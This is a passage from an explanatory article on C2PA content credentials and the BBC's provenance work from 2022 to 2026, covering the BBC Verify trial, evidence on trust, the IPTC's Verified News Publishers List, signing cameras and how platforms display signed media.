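C2PA allows self-signed certificates, which can carry a pseudonym, for people who can't get a certificate from a recognised authority. A journalist can add a source's certificate to a private "address book", and the journalist's validator will then accept that source's videos. This helps a source who already knows a journalist, but it does little for a protester who posts directly to the public. Validators can't come with anyone already in the address book, so each viewer would have to add the protester by hand.

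Many of the other safeguards are advice to software makers. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that real products could override the privacy guidance. Looking back after four years, Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory (2025), in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*, valued being able to cite the principles in technical arguments without reopening the debate about values each time. But they thought it was too early to tell whether C2PA's members would put the recommended protections ahead of commercial pressures.

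Earnshaw and colleagues at the BBC predicted something close to what Gregory feared, that once most publishers had adopted the standard, a missing manifest would look suspicious, as a company website does without the browser's padlock. WITNESS argued in March 2025 that a significant portion of online content will always lack traceable provenance. If both are right, wider adoption will lead people to suspect honest footage from those who can't sign it.

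## From the standard to BBC Verify, 2022 to 2026

In April 2022, less than three months after C2PA released version 1.0 of its standard, a missile killed dozens of people at a railway station in Kramatorsk, in Ukraine's Donbas region. A fake BBC News video then blamed Ukraine for the attack. The BBC's press team said it was trying to get the video taken down. People had shared it hundreds of thousands of times, according to Overeem's fact-check for the news agency AFP, *Video claiming ‘Ukraine responsible for train station attack’ was not produced by BBC*. Laura Ellis told IBC, which runs the broadcasting industry's annual convention in Amsterdam, that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials".

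IBC credits a BBC Verify journalist with exposing the fake, but BBC Verify, the broadcaster's team for checking images, video and claims, did not launch until May 2023. In 2022 a BBC spokesperson told the American fact-checking site PolitiFact that two older teams, BBC Monitoring and Reality Check, often found and debunked such imitations.

The new standard could not have exposed the video either, because the BBC was not yet signing its real reports. Almost two years later, it began signing a small part of its output.

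### The trial of March 2024

On 4 March 2024, a button labelled "how we verified this" appeared under some of BBC Verify's images and videos on the BBC News site and app. It opened a panel listing the journalists' checks, which might include comparing the location with other pictures, confirming that the weather and shadows suited the supposed time and place, or searching for older copies of the footage. The BBC announced the feature in *New technology to show why images and video are genuine* (2024).

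*Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes the system behind the panel. BBC Verify already had an internal tool for collecting and approving *user-generated content*, pictures and video from members of the public. BBC engineers added a plug-in that turned the journalists' notes into C2PA assertions. It used ClaimReview, an existing format for publishing fact-checks, so the BBC did not have to invent its own. The plug-in then signed the manifest with a certificate from Truepic. A link in the panel opened the file on the Content Credentials website, where a validator checked that nobody had changed the picture or the notes since the BBC signed them. The engineers designed the system to add almost no work for journalists.

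The trial used footage from the public partly because the BBC had to check it by hand anyway. If a resident films a flood on an ordinary phone, the file arrives with no manifest, and a journalist has to work out where and when it was filmed. The plug-in recorded those conclusions in place of the data a C2PA camera would have supplied. The BBC's earlier research had also found that people trusted this kind of material most, ahead of professional pictures.

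Readers on the BBC's own site already knew who had published the picture, and could read the panel without any cryptography. The signature becomes useful when the file leaves the site. The BBC said in its announcement that the embedded record "stays with the content wherever it goes", but this is untrue on any platform that strips metadata. Bevan and colleagues explained that they began on the BBC's pages because other platforms would take time to display credentials. The trial could therefore show whether readers liked an explanation of the checks, but not whether signatures protect people from fakes elsewhere.

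### Whether it raised trust

BBC researchers had been studying how to display provenance since 2021. They surveyed 200 people and interviewed 15 about what they wanted to see. In the survey, 89% agreed that showing provenance information was useful, and 76% preferred a medium amount of it. People under 35 cared more about who took, owned and published a picture, while older people cared more about facts such as the date and time. The interviewees wanted to know whether somebody, ideally an independent body, had verified an image. The BBC's panel did not offer independent verification, because the BBC was reporting its own checks.

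The researchers also tested trust in editorial, stock and user-generated images. Adding provenance information mostly left trust unchanged but increased it in some cases, including trust in BBC News content among people who did not use the BBC. Without the information, participants trusted user-generated images most and editorial images least, but with it they trusted all three equally.

This levelling could mean that provenance information lowers trust in the public's footage, the kind of material used in the trial. If trust in that footage started at 6 out of ten and trust in the other two kinds at 5 and 4, and provenance information brought all three to 5, the average would stay the same but trust in the public's footage would fall. This is only a possibility, because the published accounts give neither the real scores nor the number of people who took the image tests. Even without a fall,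 the trial used the material for which trust had the least room to rise.

A poll of 1,200 people, with three multiple-choice questions, produced much more favourable results. Monday and Strappelli (2024) report in *Does provenance build trust?* that 83% said they trusted the media more after seeing the BBC's Content Credentials, and 96% found the credentials useful. They describe the poll as limited and self-selecting, and call for more representative trials.

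The 83% figure doesn't show that the panel raised trust among BBC readers in general. People chose whether to answer, and those who liked the panel were probably more willing to do so. About 996 people gave the favourable answer. If 50,000 people had seen the panel, that would be 2% of them, and we wouldn't know what most of the others thought. The poll also had no comparison group. Respondents judged how their own trust had changed, which is a much weaker test than comparing the trust of people who did and didn't see the panel.

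Better evidence came later from outside the BBC. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* describes an online experiment with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each person judged six news previews with images, shown either without a provenance label or with one at one of three levels of detail. The labels made the images seem more credible and raised trust in the source. According to IPTC's account of the findings, less trusted news brands gained more. That would fit the BBC's result, in which the increase for BBC News came from people who did not already use it.

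So labels can probably raise trust, at least in an experiment where people are shown the label. That is desirable only if the labelled picture is trustworthy.

### The Haiti correction

Less than four weeks into the trial, the BBC had to correct one of its verified videos, which showed an incident at a cemetery in Haiti with audible gunfire. On 28 March 2024 the BBC added a correction to *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, the page that had introduced the feature. A social media user had edited in some of the gunfire from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted that passage and rewrote its commentary.

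This clip probably carried credentials, since the BBC put the correction on the tool's launch page, but the correction doesn't settle the question. Marcus (2024), in *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, wrote on launch day that a BBC story about gangs storming a major prison in Haiti included signed media, but did not list the clips.

If so, the BBC would have vouched for a partly false soundtrack, and the video would still have passed every technical check because the false gunfire was already in the file when the BBC signed it.

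Muting the sound also produces a new file, which needs a new signature. Anyone who had saved the first version would still have a copy that passed validation. Under Origin's original design, the BBC could have recorded a withdrawal in the shared ledger, but it can't add one to the manifest inside a file that someone has already downloaded. The Times's interviewees had warned that a mistake like this could make them stop trusting the signal. On the other hand, a publisher that sets out its checks gives outsiders something specific to challenge. The BBC said that somebody had pointed out the problem, but it didn't say whether the panel had helped them find it.

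### Origin moves to the IPTC

The trial needed a trust list that would identify the BBC as a news publisher, and other publishers needed a way to join the list. Project Origin was badly placed to run it. The IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025) describes Origin as a collaboration agreement between a few companies with "no structure to scale". The IPTC, a standards body, took over the work in 2024 and created a Media Provenance Committee to continue it.

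Bruce MacCormack became the committee's chair, and BBC staff took charge of two of its three working groups. According to IPTC, Charlie Halford leads the group that sets the rules for publishers' certificates. Ellis leads the group that promotes the technology to the news industry and the public, a post Judy Parnall held in September 2024.

That month the IPTC launched the first phase of its Verified News Publishers List, with certificates for the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR. The IPTC verified each applicant's identity, and Truepic issued the certificate. The IPTC and the BBC also released Origin Verify, an online validator that displays a mark when a listed publisher has signed a file. The IPTC later added Deutsche Welle and AFP to the list, and accepted certificates from a second company, GlobalSign.

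Like Origin, the list does not indicate whether a publisher's stories are true. The IPTC will revoke a certificate if someone compromises its private key, but has ruled out doing so for editorial reasons (IPTC, 2024), so the BBC could not have lost its place over the Haiti error. This policy protects publishers from political pressure on the list's managers, but a listed publisher could mislead people repeatedly and keep its mark.

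Origin had promised not to shut out small publishers. The IPTC limited entry at first, and acknowledged in its December 2024 policy that the requirements might be restrictive while it managed the number of applicants. By July 2026 any news publisher could apply. In its FAQ for publishers, IPTC (2026) puts the price of a certificate at from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. Most of the expense comes from connecting the signing software to the newsroom's systems, which is harder for a local paper with no engineers.

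### A second certificate

In 2024 the IPTC said a key requirement for many media outlets was that the publisher should be the signer. C2PA was already changing that with version 2.0 of its standard, which removed the signer's organisational identity from the core of the manifest. C2PA then set up a conformance programme, which assesses cameras and software against the specification and a set of security requirements. Only products that pass can obtain certificates that lead back to C2PA's official trust list.

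A BBC photograph that follows the current rules would need two signatures. The signing software signs the manifest, which records how the picture was made and edited. The BBC can use its own software for this if that software has passed the programme. The BBC then uses a separate certificate to sign an *identity assertion*, a statement that it published the picture. The rules for this statement come from another standards group, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). A validator checks the software's certificate against C2PA's list and the BBC's certificate against a list such as the IPTC's, which CAWG requires compliant validators to support.

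The conformance programme makes it harder for someone to get a trusted certificate for badly secured software, and a person who needs anonymity can leave out the identity assertion. The drawback for news publishers is that identity, which Origin set out to provide, is optional. MacCormack told the IPTC's Toronto summit in April 2026 that "C2PA alone is insufficient", because vendors might support the core standard without the identity rules. In July, the IPTC knew of only one commercial signing product, Trufo's, with built-in support for its recommended method.

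The change also made older work less useful. Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum warned the Toronto audience that implementations of early versions no longer work with validators built for recent ones. Images the BBC signed in 2024 may therefore fail in a current validator, even if nobody has edited them. The IPTC changed Origin Verify to check files against both the old and new trust lists during the transition.

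### Cameras, editing and recovered credentials

In March 2025, a year after the BBC Verify launch, Halford said the technology was "still in trial phase at the BBC". The BBC was looking for the uses most valuable to its audience. Pennington (2025) reported in *Content Credentials breaks through but can it achieve industrial scale?* that no broadcaster had yet put C2PA into regular use for news.

Cost was a large part of the problem. A news report passes through many editing steps, and few of the products used in them supported C2PA. The BBC had also written some of its own software, which no vendor would update. Halford hoped that ordinary products would eventually support C2PA at no extra cost. There was editorial work too. If a camera in a war zone records exact coordinates, somebody has to decide whether publishing them would endanger the crew.

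In 2025, the BBC and the British news producer ITN led an industry project to build a free, open-source tool that signs media on publication, and a plug-in that checks the signed media. BBC engineers also tested a pre-release version of Sony's PXW-Z300, one of the first video cameras to sign footage as it records. They filmed the BBC's AI correspondent, Marc Cieslak, and used an AI model to replace the background. Parnall and Halford reported that the credentials let a viewer see the manipulation.

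According to Emmott's *Power to the people*, the trial signed content at the camera and at publication, but not at every editing step in between. Engineers running a demonstration know what they changed and can record it, but a dishonest editor would not record the changes they made.

The same project tested whether a fingerprint or watermark could restore credentials that a platform had stripped. Parnall and Halford reported that it could, but gave no success rates or figures for false matches, so it is hard to tell how well recovery would work on millions of cropped and recompressed clips. Recovery also requires the platform or the viewer's software to look for the watermark.

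### Who signs the news in 2026

In September 2025, France Télévisions, the French public broadcaster, began signing its 1pm and 8pm news bulletins every day. IPTC called it the first news provider in the world to sign its daily news routinely. The broadcaster signs each finished bulletin as a single video file and posts it on a special page of its news site. This avoids most of the editing costs that Halford described, because the tools used before publication don't have to support C2PA. But the signature mainly reaches people who visit that page or find a copy with its metadata intact.

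BBC engineers helped Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, track the provenance of pictures from the camera to the published page, which the BBC's 2024 trial had not attempted. Suspilne credits BBC R&D with initiating the project. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two C2PA cameras and for services that transfer and process their pictures securely. Visitors to Suspilne's website can click a "cr" mark on a photograph to see where it came from and how it was edited. When the BBC announced the work in CEETV's *BBC: Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026) that July, the feature was in beta testing for images, with sound and video to follow. Suspilne also passed the conformance programme, though two cameras can cover only a fraction of a national broadcaster's output.

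There is no public evidence that the BBC routinely signs its content. In its July 2026 answers, the IPTC names France Télévisions, but not the BBC, as a broadcaster that signs its news, although the BBC sits on C2PA's steering committee and BBC staff help run the IPTC's work. At the April summit, Parnall and Ellis were still presenting research on a video player that signals AI-manipulated content and offers viewers related fact checks.

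The IPTC also runs Metawatch, a monthly survey of photographs on news sites. IPTC's *BBC News* (2026) covers the lead images of 20 articles from the BBC's UK news feed at the start of October 2026, and reports no C2PA data in any of them. The sample is small. If 14% of the BBC's lead images carried manifests, a random sample of 20 would still contain none about one time in 20. The survey also left out video and pictures further down the page, where signed BBC Verify material might be. All 20 images came through Akamai, one of the *content delivery networks* that store copies of files close to users. Such networks can strip metadata when they resize a picture, and IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges that its check can't reliably tell whether a manifest was stripped or never existed. Even so, the result makes it very unlikely that BBC readers routinely receive signed photographs.

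In November 2026 Metawatch found C2PA data in 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 news sites, or about 40 images. The July survey had found 15 such images. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed six of those 15, the IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No news publisher was the main signer of any.

### What the platforms show

In 2024 the BBC said it would work with social networks so that credentials would appear wherever people read the news. By July 2026 the IPTC could point to several large platforms that used the data, in different ways:

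- LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on images and videos with valid credentials, and users can see who signed them.
- TikTok checks uploads for manifests so that it can label AI-generated videos automatically.
- YouTube uses manifests to tell viewers that a camera captured the footage.

Only LinkedIn's display comes close to what Origin wanted, which was to tell viewers that a clip came from the BBC. A platform can read a manifest when someone uploads a video, label the video as AI-generated, and then send viewers a copy without the manifest. Google, Meta and Amazon have joined the BBC on C2PA's steering committee, and C2PA announced that TikTok had joined on 28 July 2026. But membership does not oblige a company to display a publisher's name. X and Apple were still outside the effort when Pennington surveyed it in 2025. Angela Pacienza, executive editor of Canada's *Globe and Mail*, told the Toronto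 summit that "big tech is not going to help us".

Origin's partners had wanted players to treat missing provenance as neutral until most media carried it. The IPTC's working group on advocacy, which Ellis leads, now hopes that a lack of C2PA data will in future be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy, according to its July 2026 answers. WITNESS had warned against this on behalf of people who can't sign their footage. For now, the rule would also count against the news industry, because it would cast doubt on more than 99% of the photographs that Metawatch collected from news sites for the November survey.
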